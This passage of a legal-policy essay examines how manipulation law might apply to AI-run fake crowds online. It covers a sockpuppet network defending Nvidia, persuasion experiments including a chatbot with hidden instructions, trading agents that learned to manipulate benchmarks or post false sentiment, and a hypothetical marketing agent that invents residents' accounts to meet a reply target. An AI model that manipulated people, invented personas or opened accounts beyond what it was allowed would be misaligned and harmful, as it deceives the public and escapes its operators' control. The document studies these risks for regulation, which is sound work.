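In early November 2026 the *Financial Times* published contested allegations linking Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to Chinese intelligence. Dozens of accounts defended him. Six of them used nearly the same words to argue that Huang had made clear in May that Nvidia's most advanced chips were not going to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified them as part of a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit, which had posted thousands of times about Nvidia and related subjects since November 2025.

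The personas included day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and an artist who sketches in pencil. X listed about 80 per cent of them as in the United States, but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong. The accounts argued against limits on chip exports and replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports such limits. They also promoted the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that the operator had several clients. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find out who was behind them.

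If those findings are right, this is the clearest of the four cases, because one operator covertly controlled hundreds of accounts that looked independent, which made support for Nvidia's position look wider than it was. It would not matter whether Huang's defenders were right about the chips, or whether AI or paid staff wrote the posts. A prosecutor would also not need to prove the foreign link or the commercial purpose that existing British and American rules require.

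It does not, however, cover whoever paid for the work. A client who ordered 400 fake supporters should be as guilty as the operator, but one who paid a public relations firm for "online engagement" may not have known the supporters would be fake. Nvidia would be in neither position if its statement is accurate. Legislators would need to add a rule for people who commission such a network, and they could copy the American rule on fake followers, which covers buyers who knew or should have known the followers were fake.

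### Where the draft still goes wrong

The draft does not cover the most successful recent fakes. The Russian operation uncovered in October relied on one fictitious think-tank researcher, and inventing one expert does not misrepresent how many people hold a view. The seven invented journalists in the Iranian operation might count as "many", but the harm came more from the newspapers' credibility than from the number of bylines. Laws on fraud and foreign interference fit these operations better.

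A rule against faking popularity may also cover people whom nobody wants to prosecute, such as a teenager who likes her own jokes from four accounts or a café owner who praises his own soup on a neighbourhood page under three names. A threshold of 50 accounts would exempt both of them, but it would also exempt an operator with 49, which is plenty in a small town. Section 9(a)(1) has no such threshold, so a single wash trade can violate it. A regulator could instead compare the amount of fake activity with the amount of genuine activity. The café owner's three posts would then matter only if almost nobody else had reviewed the soup, and even then a warning would probably be enough.

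Researchers are a harder case because some people who study bots have to run them, and IntelEye described its accounts as defensive research. Article 12 suggests a defence with two conditions, a legitimate reason and a practice that a regulator accepted in advance. IntelEye would have failed the second because it did not tell the platforms. A university could meet it by registering its experiment and telling participants afterwards. But Article 12 also makes the accused prove the defence, and requiring citizens to justify a post to the state is different from requiring traders to justify an order to a regulator. If legislators borrowed the defence, the prosecution should have to disprove it once the accused had produced some evidence.

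## Whether anyone must show that prices or beliefs moved

Under the draft definition, a prosecutor would not have to show that the fake accounts changed anybody's mind. A defendant might object that 5,000 posts nobody believed did no harm. Only some financial offences require proof of an effect, and regulators have struggled with those.

### Rules with and without an effect

The four-part test for commodity price manipulation requires proof that the accused caused an artificial price, but the bans on spoofing and wash trading require no proof of any effect. The CFTC can also charge attempted manipulation, which requires proof that the accused intended to create an artificial price and took some step towards doing so, but not that the attempt succeeded.

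The proof required can also depend on who brings the case. The SEC can punish a wash trade that never moved the price. A private investor who sues over a wash trade under Section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act must have bought or sold at a price the trade affected. This division seems sensible because the SEC protects everyone who relies on the market, while the investor wants repayment of a loss and should have to prove it.

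### CFTC v. Wilson

The CFTC lost its case against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson, even though nobody disputed that DRW had moved the price. DRW began trading a new interest-rate contract in 2010. Holders received or paid cash each day as the contract's official price changed, and only bids made during a short settlement window counted towards that price. According to JD Supra, the CFTC alleged that DRW placed bids in that window over seven months in 2011 to affect the price. The agency put the unlawful profit at $20 million or more, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court Rules Against CFTC in Commodities Manipulation Bench Trial*.

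Other traders valued the contract like an ordinary interest rate swap, a private agreement between two parties, but DRW thought its daily cash payments made it worth more. DRW held the side that received cash when interest rates rose, so it could invest the money at the higher rates. It paid out when rates fell and borrowing was cheap. Judge Richard Sullivan, who heard the case without a jury, agreed that the two products were not equivalent, according to National Law Review.

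The CFTC therefore needed evidence of what the price should have been. It argued instead that bids intended to influence a price are illegitimate, which makes the resulting price artificial by definition. On that reasoning, proving intent would also prove the effect, and the requirement of an artificial price would be redundant. The judge rejected this argument and called the conclusions of the agency's expert witness "absurd" and "circular" (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2018). He ruled for DRW in November 2018, five years after the CFTC brought the case.

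The claim of attempted manipulation also failed, because the CFTC had not shown that DRW meant to create an artificial price. Skadden's *Federal District Court Dismisses CFTC Price Manipulation Claims* (2018) points out that this contradicted several of the CFTC's settlements with financial institutions, which treated trading intended to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation even if it also had a legitimate purpose. Because those cases settled, the CFTC did not have to defend that theory in court. In *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, Aitan Goelman, who ran the CFTC's enforcement division when the case went to trial, describes DRW's efforts to move the price as admitted and successful.

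The failure of the attempt claim suggests that a law on public opinion would face the same problem. Even to convict someone of trying to distort opinion, a prosecutor would have to establish what undistorted opinion would have been, then show that the operator meant to move opinion away from it.

*Wilson* dealt with the CFTC's older powers. Since 2011 the agency has also had a fraud rule modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which does not require proof of an artificial price. Prosecutors relied on it to convict Neil Phillips.

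### How economists measure an abnormal price

When a case does depend on price, the usual tool is an event study, which estimates how a share's price would have moved on a given day without the event. Suppose someone spreads a false takeover rumour about the small company on a day when the whole market rises 1 per cent. Over the past year its shares have typically moved 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent in the market, so they should have risen by 1.2 per cent. Instead they rise by 8 per cent, from $10.00 to $10.80. The difference, 6.8 per cent, is the abnormal return.

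The economist then checks whether 6.8 per cent is unusual for this company. Suppose the abnormal return on ordinary days has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical spread) of 2 percentage points. The return on the day of the rumour is then 3.4 standard deviations from normal. If abnormal returns followed a bell curve, a gap that large would occur by chance on about one day in 1,500. Real shares have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the result would still be strong evidence.

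Small companies' shares often move far more. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same 6.8 per cent would be only 1.4 standard deviations from normal, and chance would produce a gap that big about one day in six. The method therefore works worst for the thinly traded shares that manipulators prefer. It also fails if the company announced good sales that morning, because the economist cannot tell which news moved the price. An event study can show only that a price moved abnormally, so it would not have helped the CFTC against DRW, where everyone agreed that the price had moved and the dispute was over whether the new price was wrong.

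### An event study of online talk

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) applies the method to a real influence campaign by Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group that researchers tied to the false video about James Talarico. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the group released 11 invented stories in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife bought yachts, property and other luxuries. The stories contained words such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", which hardly anyone had used in posts about Zelenskyy before. The researchers could therefore count the X posts that mentioned him along with one of these words, and compare each week with the four weeks before the story appeared.

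Before a story came out, these words appeared in less than 0.1 per cent of posts about Zelenskyy. Their share averaged 7.5 per cent in the week after it came out, and a week later it was 1 per cent. X averages about 75,000 posts a day mentioning him, so 7.5 per cent is about 5,600 posts a day. The share of posts accusing him of any kind of corruption rose from 10 to about 17 per cent, so the stories did not merely replace older accusations. The new stories also accounted for over 5 per cent of Google searches about him in the first week.

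This is good evidence that a campaign changed what people talked about, but weaker evidence that it changed what they thought, because the keyword count includes people who mocked or debunked the stories. The corruption figure leaves out debunking, but the AI model's sorting of the posts matched that of human coders only 73 per cent of the time. The method also needs a distinctive word. An investigator in the tap-water case would have to search for "water", which residents were using anyway.

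Warren and colleagues report that earlier research on foreign campaigns found no change in votes or attitudes. They think such research may understate the effect, because people in the comparison group, who did not see the original messages, may have heard the same story from a friend. They also argue that a campaign may not need to change beliefs to work. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, says in an interview that policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*).

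If he is right, the harm lies in the false signal, which supports an offence that doesn't require proof that beliefs changed. The draft has a problem, however, because Storm-1516 mostly spreads its stories through paid influencers with real followers. A French government unit examined 77 of these stories and did not find widespread use of bot networks. An offence limited to fake crowds would therefore largely miss Storm-1516, the campaign whose effect researchers have measured best.

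Other specialists are cautious about claims that campaigns change opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an October review, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (2020) reports that a team she led similarly thought it impossible to determine whether Russian trolls had affected the 2016 presidential election. The 2020 paper nonetheless proposes engagement, such as clicks on advertisements, as a measure of impact. But engagement shows only that people noticed something, and operators can fake it.

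### Experiments on AI persuasion

Evidence that AI can change minds is much stronger when researchers choose who talks to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. One month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

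These are points on a scale, so a shift of 10 does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. A swarm would also post short messages more often than it would hold long conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 200-word messages, and those from two of the models moved readers by roughly 7 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 point, which somewhat eases the concern about swarms that study each target.

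AI may not be much better than people at changing attitudes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which 5,198 people either talked to a chatbot that favoured immigration, watched a video of a human advocate or did neither. The chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 scale points and the video by 0.349. After five weeks the shifts were 0.206 and 0.196.

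The most realistic test appeared in November. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

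Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If support for a monthly payment were a vote, those would be swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero. The hidden version had few chances to work because it raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten participants never saw the subject come up, although the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. Participants who received more of the arguments did not change their minds more. They also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

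Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger, because they pay people to have a conversation that would seldom happen otherwise. A swarm can post without waiting for someone to start a conversation, but it cannot make anyone read its posts. None of the participants thought they were watching neighbours agree with one another, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about faked consensus.

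### From an experiment to one town

Even a perfect experiment would not prove that the tap-water operator changed the town's opinion. An experiment compares groups that differ only in what the researchers did to them, and the town has no such comparison group. The same problem arises in toxic chemical cases, where a study may show that a chemical causes cancer, but the claimant must still show that it caused his own cancer.

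An example shows how hard that would be. Suppose the town has 20,000 adults, one in ten reads a worried post, and the post moves each reader by 7 points out of 100. The town's average then moves by 0.7 points. If the effect faded as quickly as it did after the conversations with GPT-4o, less than 0.3 points would be left after a month. Two surveys of 1,000 residents, one before the campaign and one after, could differ by 2 points through chance alone, and nobody would have thought to run the first one.

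The actual effect could still be larger than calculated, because readers talk to their families and 4,000 real people post the next day, or smaller, because the water company publishes its test results. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close election, so the harm may be serious even where no court could find it.

### Simulated crowds

Some researchers instead simulate a public, which lets them repeat the run without the fake accounts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, used 200 language models to imitate Reddit users with known posting histories. They then added 80 AI agents that argued for the less popular side. After 50 rounds of discussion, 35.2 per cent of the simulated users opposed capitalism, compared with 2 per cent without the agents. Opposition to abortion was 20 per cent instead of 7.5, but opposition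 to feminism hardly changed.

In the simulation, the effect on opinion depended on how many agents took part and how long they stayed. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents made no detectable difference, and an effect appeared only at 40. When the researchers removed 80 agents after ten rounds, opinion soon went most of the way back, but when they removed them after 30 rounds, the shift lasted to the end. If real communities behaved like this, an operator could delete the accounts before investigators arrived, and real people's opinions would stay changed.

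That is far from certain, because the simulated people were language models, which may be easier or harder to sway than residents, and the researchers measured positions taken in posts, not beliefs. The effect also varied from 0.5 to 33.2 points across three of the topics, so an expert witness could not use these results to estimate what happened with a new topic such as tap water. The simulations are more useful to a network that wants to know how early it must act.

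### When a false belief moves a price

The effect of a false belief on a market is sometimes visible within minutes. On 22 May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Press reports that day described a fall in the S&P 500 index of about 0.3 per cent at most, with a recovery within minutes. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so that fall comes to about $105 billion. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* puts the losses at $500 billion "within minutes", which looks several times too high.

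An earlier hoax had a larger effect relative to the size of the market. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena 2026) estimates that the index lost $136 billion in three minutes. Both times prices recovered once traders learned the truth, which is evidence that the hoax had caused the fall.

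Wang and Saxena focus mainly on AI agents that trade shares. Robinhood, a US broker, already lets customers connect such agents to their accounts. In tests covering 15 US stocks, the researchers found that one fabricated post can push many similar agents into the same trade at the same time, because the agents read the same feeds and reason similarly. They measured the agents' decisions, not prices in a live market. The effect on prices would depend on how much money such agents control and how quickly other traders bet against them. Tom Lin, a law professor, warns in Temple Law's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* (2026) that misinformation could now destabilise markets before anyone has time to correct it.

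AI traders might make an effect easier to prove. An investigator who has an agent's records can run it again without the fabricated post and see whether it still sells, which is impossible with a fund manager or a resident who bought bottled water. A similar test would probably work on the chatbots that repeated the accusation against Talarico, if the companies had kept a record of the pages the chatbots consulted.

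### What a prosecutor could prove online

An offence that required a change in belief would be close to unenforceable. The CFTC could not prove an artificial price even though a price was published every day, the formula for setting it was known and the defendant admitted trying to raise it. A prosecutor in the tap-water case would have none of these advantages.

A prosecutor could prove some effects other than changed beliefs. The network's records would show that the fake posts put the topic on the trending list, and if the campaign used an unusual word, an event study might show a change in what people talked about. Legislators could safely mention such effects, but they should not make them a condition of guilt. An operator has done the same thing whether the network catches its 5,000 accounts an hour before the topic trends or misses them.

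European law offers a compromise, because Article 12 covers signals that are "likely" to mislead as well as those that do. Experiments are much more useful under that standard, because an expert could use them to tell a court how people usually respond to messages like the operator's without claiming to know how this town responded. The AI Act also accepts proof of likelihood, but what must be likely is significant harm, which the persuasion experiments did not measure.

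A drawback of an offence based on conduct is that it would cover many failed attempts, since most fake networks probably reach hardly anyone. Fox and colleagues would ban a trading strategy only if it is profitable often enough to matter, and DiResta's doubts about influence campaigns suggest that legislators should ask whether such campaigns work often enough to matter before creating heavy penalties. In sentencing, a judge could consider how much the fake accounts inflated a count and how many people saw it, both of which the platform can estimate from its own records. A café seeking compensation for customers who stopped drinking its tap water should still have to prove that the fake accounts drove them away, just as a private investor must show that a wash trade affected the price.

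## Whose intent counts when an AI system does the manipulating

If the offence is based on fake accounts, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone believed them, but a court would still have to consider the accused's intent. The draft definition leaves open whether an operator must have meant to give a false impression. This hardly matters when someone opens 5,000 accounts by hand, because nobody does that by accident. But an AI agent able to create accounts might open that many to meet a target for clicks, without any person having thought of creating a fake crowd.

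### From accident to specific intent

Suppose a trader's program sells heavily just before the market closes, and the closing price falls from $10.00 to $9.80. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, ranks the degrees of blame the law might apply. Under strict liability, the trader is responsible because his program's sales lowered the price. Under a negligence standard, he is responsible if a careful trader would have tested the program first. He is reckless if he had watched the program do the same thing twice before and left it running. He acts with intent if he meant the program to make those sales, and with specific intent if he also meant the sales to produce an artificial price.

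American futures law puts price manipulation at the top of this scale, because the four-part test for it requires specific intent. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, spoofing also requires more than recklessness, so a trader whose faulty program cancels thousands of orders is not a spoofer, no matter how careless he was.

Securities fraud under Section 10(b) requires scienter, as the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into special accounts that did not exist, and he helped hide the scheme by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a careful audit would have uncovered the rule about the mail. The Court ruled that carelessness was not enough, partly because the word "manipulative" in Section 10(b) implies a deliberate attempt to deceive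 investors. Four years later it applied the same requirement to cases the SEC brings under that section. It has never decided whether recklessness counts, though the appeals courts generally accept that it does.

Under Rule 180.1, the fraud rule the CFTC adopted in 2011, recklessness explicitly satisfies the intent requirement. The agency describes recklessness as conduct so far from ordinary care that it is very hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, by Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, discusses the agency's new rules.

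The main parts of Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation mention no mental state. A regulator looks at the signal that an order gave or was likely to give, and the article's examples include orders from trading algorithms. Someone who spreads false information must at least have had reason to know it was false. Breaking these rules can lead to fines, but a 2014 EU directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime, punishable by prison, only when it is serious and intentional.

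An AI system poses little difficulty under the European test, but the American standards all depend on a person's state of mind. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), on trading agents for ordinary investors, notes that scienter is harder to analyse where no individual formed the intent. Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, distinguished cases where intent is hard to prove from cases where none exists. When he wrote, the CFTC's actions against high-speed traders had rested on evidence that people directed the trading. Staff at Optiver, which paid $14 million over its oil trades, had openly discussed "hammering" the price. A self-learning system could make the same trades without any such discussion.

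### An outside position as evidence of purpose

Few traders write down a plan to manipulate, so prosecutors look for another holding that gained from the trades. Suppose a trader has agreed to sell 500,000 shares at the day's closing price. In the last ten minutes she buys 20,000 shares, which lifts the price from $10.00 to $10.20. She pays $10.10 on average and resells them the next day at $10.00, losing $2,000. But the agreement brings her an extra 20 cents on each of the 500,000 shares, or $100,000. The purchases make no sense on their own, which suggests that she made them to raise the closing price.

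The Supreme Court said in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that personal financial gain may weigh heavily in favour of finding scienter, although a case can succeed without it. But a motive does not prove intent. An airline that has bought fuel futures gains when fuel prices rise, even if it did nothing to raise them. DRW also stood to gain from its bids, and it won its case because the judge accepted that it believed the contract was worth more.

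The tap-water operator may have no financial stake in what residents believe. A prosecutor might point instead to a political interest, since the mayor's opponent gains if residents blame the mayor, but everyone who plans to vote for the opponent gains too. Treating political opinions as a motive would put campaigners under suspicion merely for having them. A financial motive applies to far fewer people, because very few investors have a contract that depends on a particular day's closing price.

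Spending is a better clue to intent. Since anyone can post under one name for free, paying for 5,000 accounts, and for the means to disguise where they come from, makes sense only if readers or the trending software will count them separately. Like the trader's $2,000 loss, the expense is evidence of a purpose, whether or not the operator dislikes the mayor. Another explanation is still possible, such as IntelEye's claim that it was doing research. Invoices can also show that a client ordered a crowd of accounts. A case under a law that requires a further aim, such as California's condition about influencing a vote, would still need evidence of that aim.

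AI may also leave evidence that human conspirators avoid leaving, because an operator has to tell the agents what to do and the instructions may still be on file. Carroll and colleagues list incentives, along with intent, covertness and harm, among the concepts used to define AI manipulation. An AI system's incentive is the goal or reward that somebody set for it, so a court may be able to read it. An instruction to make 5,000 accounts look like worried neighbours is as incriminating as an email saying the same thing. An instruction to maximise profit or clicks is less incriminating, even though several experiments show that it can be enough to produce manipulation.

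### Agents rewarded only for profit

Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, summarises experiments he ran with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. They tested whether a trading program would learn to manipulate a benchmark if its designers asked only for profit.

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) describes an early version of the market. Ten simulated investors traded one security through an order book for 10,000 time steps. Each had private reasons to buy or sell and an imperfect estimate of the security's value. An eleventh trader also held a contract tied to a benchmark, the size-weighted average price of all trades. The contract covered 40 units, while no trader could hold more than 10 units of the security, so the eleventh trader could gain more on the contract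 from a small change in the benchmark than it lost on the trades that caused the change.

In that version, the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategies themselves. The manipulator could shift its prices by 0 to 5,000 on a security worth about 100,000. Every market they tried had a stable outcome in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500.

The later experiments used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring the highest reward. The reward was profit, and nobody instructed the programs to move the benchmark. The researchers trained two programs independently, one choosing from a fixed set of actions and the other from a continuous range. Both learned to trade heavily at a loss, because the trades moved the benchmark and their contracts gained more than the trades lost.

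Suppose the benchmark is the average price of ten one-share trades, and the share is worth $10.00. The program buys two of those shares at $10.50, losing $1.00 in total. This raises the average to $10.10, so its contract on 40 shares pays an extra $4.00, leaving the program $3.00 better off. According to Rauterberg, a person who traded this way on purpose would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation.

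The other traders in the market profited because the manipulator overpaid them. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, conclude that the losers were outsiders on the opposite side of the benchmark contract. Traders who see the manipulation therefore have no reason to report it. Something similar could happen on a social network, where residents sincerely worried about the water would get more attention than usual for their posts.

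These simulations use simple opponents, so they cannot show how often a real trading program would learn to manipulate prices. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, finds that it seems to matter whether prices react to the program's own trades. He let a program search for the most profitable sequence of 800 decisions to buy, sell or wait, in a market with 900 simulated investors. After 15 million trial runs, it had found a sequence that bought heavily at the start, waited while investors who follow trends pushed the price higher, and then sold to them. When he repeated the search with recorded prices that did not react to the program's trades, it simply bought while the price was low.

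Mizuta ran the full procedure only once, which is enough to show that a program can discover manipulation. His comparison suggests that this happens only if the program can observe the effects of its actions. A trading firm therefore gets some protection by testing its programs on old prices, but that protection is missing for a marketing agent on a live social network, which can observe within minutes which posts drew replies.

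### An agent that learned to sway another trader

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a trading agent to a language model that wrote social media posts. His simulated exchange replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. About every 30 seconds the agent chose two numbers, one setting how many shares to buy or sell and the other setting the mood of a post about the share, from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). The language model then wrote the post in the style of an opinionated analyst. The agent's only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what either number meant.

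Another trader read a sample of the posts about once a minute. Software labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and this trader bought or sold according to whichever label scored highest overall. Byrd compared runs in which the agent could add posts to this trader's feed with runs in which it could only trade.

When the agent could post, its average profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Across all nine, it rose 50 per cent, from about $533 to $803 per session. The trader who followed the posts lost 14 per cent more, but this was only a rise from about $17 to $20. Most of the agent's extra $270 therefore did not come from the trader it was influencing. Some of the gain may have been luck, because results for most of the securities varied by more than $1,000 between trials. Byrd also tested the agent on the data it had trained on. The other trader could not learn to distrust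 the feed, whereas a person who kept losing money might well stop reading it.

The study is better evidence about responsibility than about the size of the danger. One of the language model's posts wrongly reported a sale of 10,000 shares and accused other traders of a pump and dump. If a person had posted that to profit from the reaction, it would have been a fairly ordinary fraud case. Here the language model had no stake in the price, the trading agent could not read, and in a real firm the engineer who connected them might have wanted only livelier marketing. Byrd warns against the "careless addition" of language models to other autonomous agents, but the main American manipulation offences all require more than carelessness.

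The agent had one voice and could control only its tone. If it could also have chosen how many accounts to post from, its reward would not have discouraged it from choosing 5,000.

### Liability without a guilty mind

Rauterberg concludes that regulators should focus less on traders' intent and more on market quality. Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, would drop the scienter requirement and ask what harm the algorithm did to the market. She is mainly concerned with deterrence. If only deliberate manipulation counts, a dishonest trader can escape liability by using an algorithm, because investigators often cannot work out what the person behind it intended. She also doubts that making algorithms more transparent would solve the problem.

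A law on fake crowds could drop the intent requirement, as Fletcher suggests, without adopting her harm test, which is hard to apply to opinions. Liability could instead depend on whether accounts under one controller appeared to be many independent people.

Senator Mark Warner's FAIRR Act, a bill from December 2023, would have made anyone who deployed an AI system liable for its breaches of securities law without proof of scienter, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent those breaches. Rauterberg points out that this is close to a negligence standard. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A student note in the NYU Journal of Law & Business compares it with Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which already makes the underwriters of a share offering liable for false statements in the registration documents unless they investigated with reasonable care.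 The note objects that a firm's precautions may fail because AI agents often go beyond the limits their programmers set.

Scopino looked for an answer in an existing rule, CFTC Regulation 166.3, which requires firms registered with the agency to supervise their business diligently. A firm breaks the rule if its system of supervision is inadequate or if it doesn't follow an adequate one, judged by what a reasonably prudent registered firm would have done. Whether the firm ignored warning signs matters a good deal, but nobody needs to have intended the misconduct.

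Scopino's examples include the broker Open E Cry, whose software miscalculated customers' profits on a Russian rouble contract for seven months, an error that one customer exploited. The firm's monitoring software could send automatic alerts about suspicious trading, but nobody had set up any that covered the whole system, and the night staff noticed nothing. The firm paid $250,000 in 2012. In January 2017 the CFTC settled its first case over poor supervision of spoofing, with another firm. Trading Technologies (2018) reports that five of that firm's traders had spoofed more than 2,500 times, and that the firm paid $25 million because it had not trained them properly and lacked adequate controls. Scopino (2020), in *Adequately Supervising the Overseers of Algo Bots*, warns firms that use trading software that "oversight failures and carelessness can lead to culpability".

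Regulation 166.3 binds only registered firms, so it would not cover an individual with a home computer. Exchange rules go further. National Law Review's *CME Group Warns Market Participants to Supervise Automated Trading Systems* explains that CME Group, the large Chicago exchange group, makes it an offence for "any party" to fail to supervise its staff and agents, and has applied this rule to trading software. One firm paid $125,000 after a programming error sent an exchange more than 27,000 unnecessary requests in a day. A social network could put a similar condition in its terms of service, though it could only punish violations by closing accounts.

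In a 2024 essay, the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a more general principle. They argued that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and that the law should treat them as risky agents and apply objective standards of care. In their view, a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software. A court could also presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable results of its actions, and hold the company responsible for them. Scopino had asked whether a firm would face the same consequences for wash trades made by its self-learning system as for those made by its human traders, and under this principle it would.

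Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, wrote a five-part series on agentic AI and securities law in 2026. In his article on manipulation, he says that the doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", an assumption that AI agents directly threaten (Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026)). He wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to proceed by trial and error, as they did with cryptocurrency. In a July instalment that Davis Polk also summarises, he predicts that "who acted" will matter less than which system produced an outcome and who is responsible for putting that system into the market.

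Lowering the standard may not be enough by itself. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, finds intent, recklessness, negligence and strict liability all inadequate for automated trading, so she turns to structural solutions. One weakness of strict liability is that it does little to deter a firm that cannot pay for the damage.

### Three fake crowds

Three cases based on the tap-water story show how much the choice of standard matters. In the original, an operator tells AI agents to pose as 5,000 worried residents. In the second, a company that sells water filters hires a marketing firm, which gives its agents a target of 3,000 replies a day and the ability to open accounts. The agents invent the residents to meet the target. The third case concerns the developer of the AI model, which neither the operator nor the marketing firm told about its plans. The table applies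 each approach as if legislators had extended it to social media.

| Standard | Operator | Marketing firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable | Liable if it ignored obvious warnings | Rarely liable |
| False signal, as in Article 12 | Liable | Liable | Not liable, as it sent no signal |
| Reasonable steps, as in the FAIRR Act | Liable | Liable unless it took precautions | Probably not liable, unless it runs the agents itself |
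| Failure to supervise | Liable if the duty covers individuals | Liable if its controls were poor | Liable only for use it could monitor |
| Risky agents without intentions | Liable | Liable as if an employee had done it | Liable if it was careless |

The operator is an easy case because his instruction shows his intent, even though the agents chose the wording and decided which resident should mention chlorine. If he had told one agent only to "get people talking about the water", but then saw 5,000 accounts on his screen and left them running, he would have adopted their conduct as his own.

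The standards differ most in the case of the marketing firm. An intent requirement would protect the firm if it set ambitious targets and didn't ask how its agents met them, which is the behaviour that worries Fletcher. A recklessness standard would help only if someone at the firm had noticed a warning sign, such as most of the replies coming from accounts less than a week old. The simulations suggest that there may often be no such obvious sign before the harm is done.

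A reasonable-steps defence seems the best fit. The firm could have stopped its agents from opening accounts, limited each client to accounts it had declared to the network, or set an alert for sudden bursts of replies. Like Open E Cry, it would have trouble explaining why it had an alert and left it off. Since the firm holds the records, a regulator could reasonably expect it to produce them. The penalty should be a fine, not prison, as in the European division between regulatory and criminal cases. A separate rule, like the FTC's on buyers of fake followers, would cover the filter company as the client.

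The same defence has to protect amateurs. A parent might ask an AI assistant to publicise a school concert and discover that it had opened 40 accounts in the names of invented families. If the parent used an ordinary product in the ordinary way and deleted the accounts on finding out, that should count as taking reasonable steps. Most of the responsibility would then move to the company that sold an assistant able to open 40 accounts without asking.

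That company is easier to blame than the developer of the underlying model. Hall's question about who put the system into the market has two plausible answers here, since the developer released the model but the operator built the swarm. A pure effects test could make the developer responsible for every swarm run on its model, even those it could not detect. Ayres and Balkin's approach is more manageable because liability would depend on whether the developer had been careless, for instance by releasing a model that would readily impersonate a whole town.

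How much care a developer can reasonably be expected to take depends on how much control it has over the model's use. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for customers who request thousands of similar messages in different voices. One that lets people download the model has to take all its precautions before release, and users can then switch the safeguards off.

Under American securities law, the SEC can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to someone else's violation, such as market manipulation. A company that kept selling model access to an operator after investigators had shown it the fake residents would meet that test, but a company that had published its model two years earlier and never heard of the town would not.

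## Proving coordination and intent from patterns of conduct

An operator who told AI agents to pose as 5,000 worried residents may have deleted the instruction, or may have run the agents on a computer that investigators never find. A prosecutor without a confession would then need pattern evidence, meaning statistical patterns in conduct that show intent or coordination. Spoofing raises the same difficulty, because a bid that a trader always meant to cancel looks exactly like one that the trader later decided to cancel.

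### Michael Coscia's trading programs

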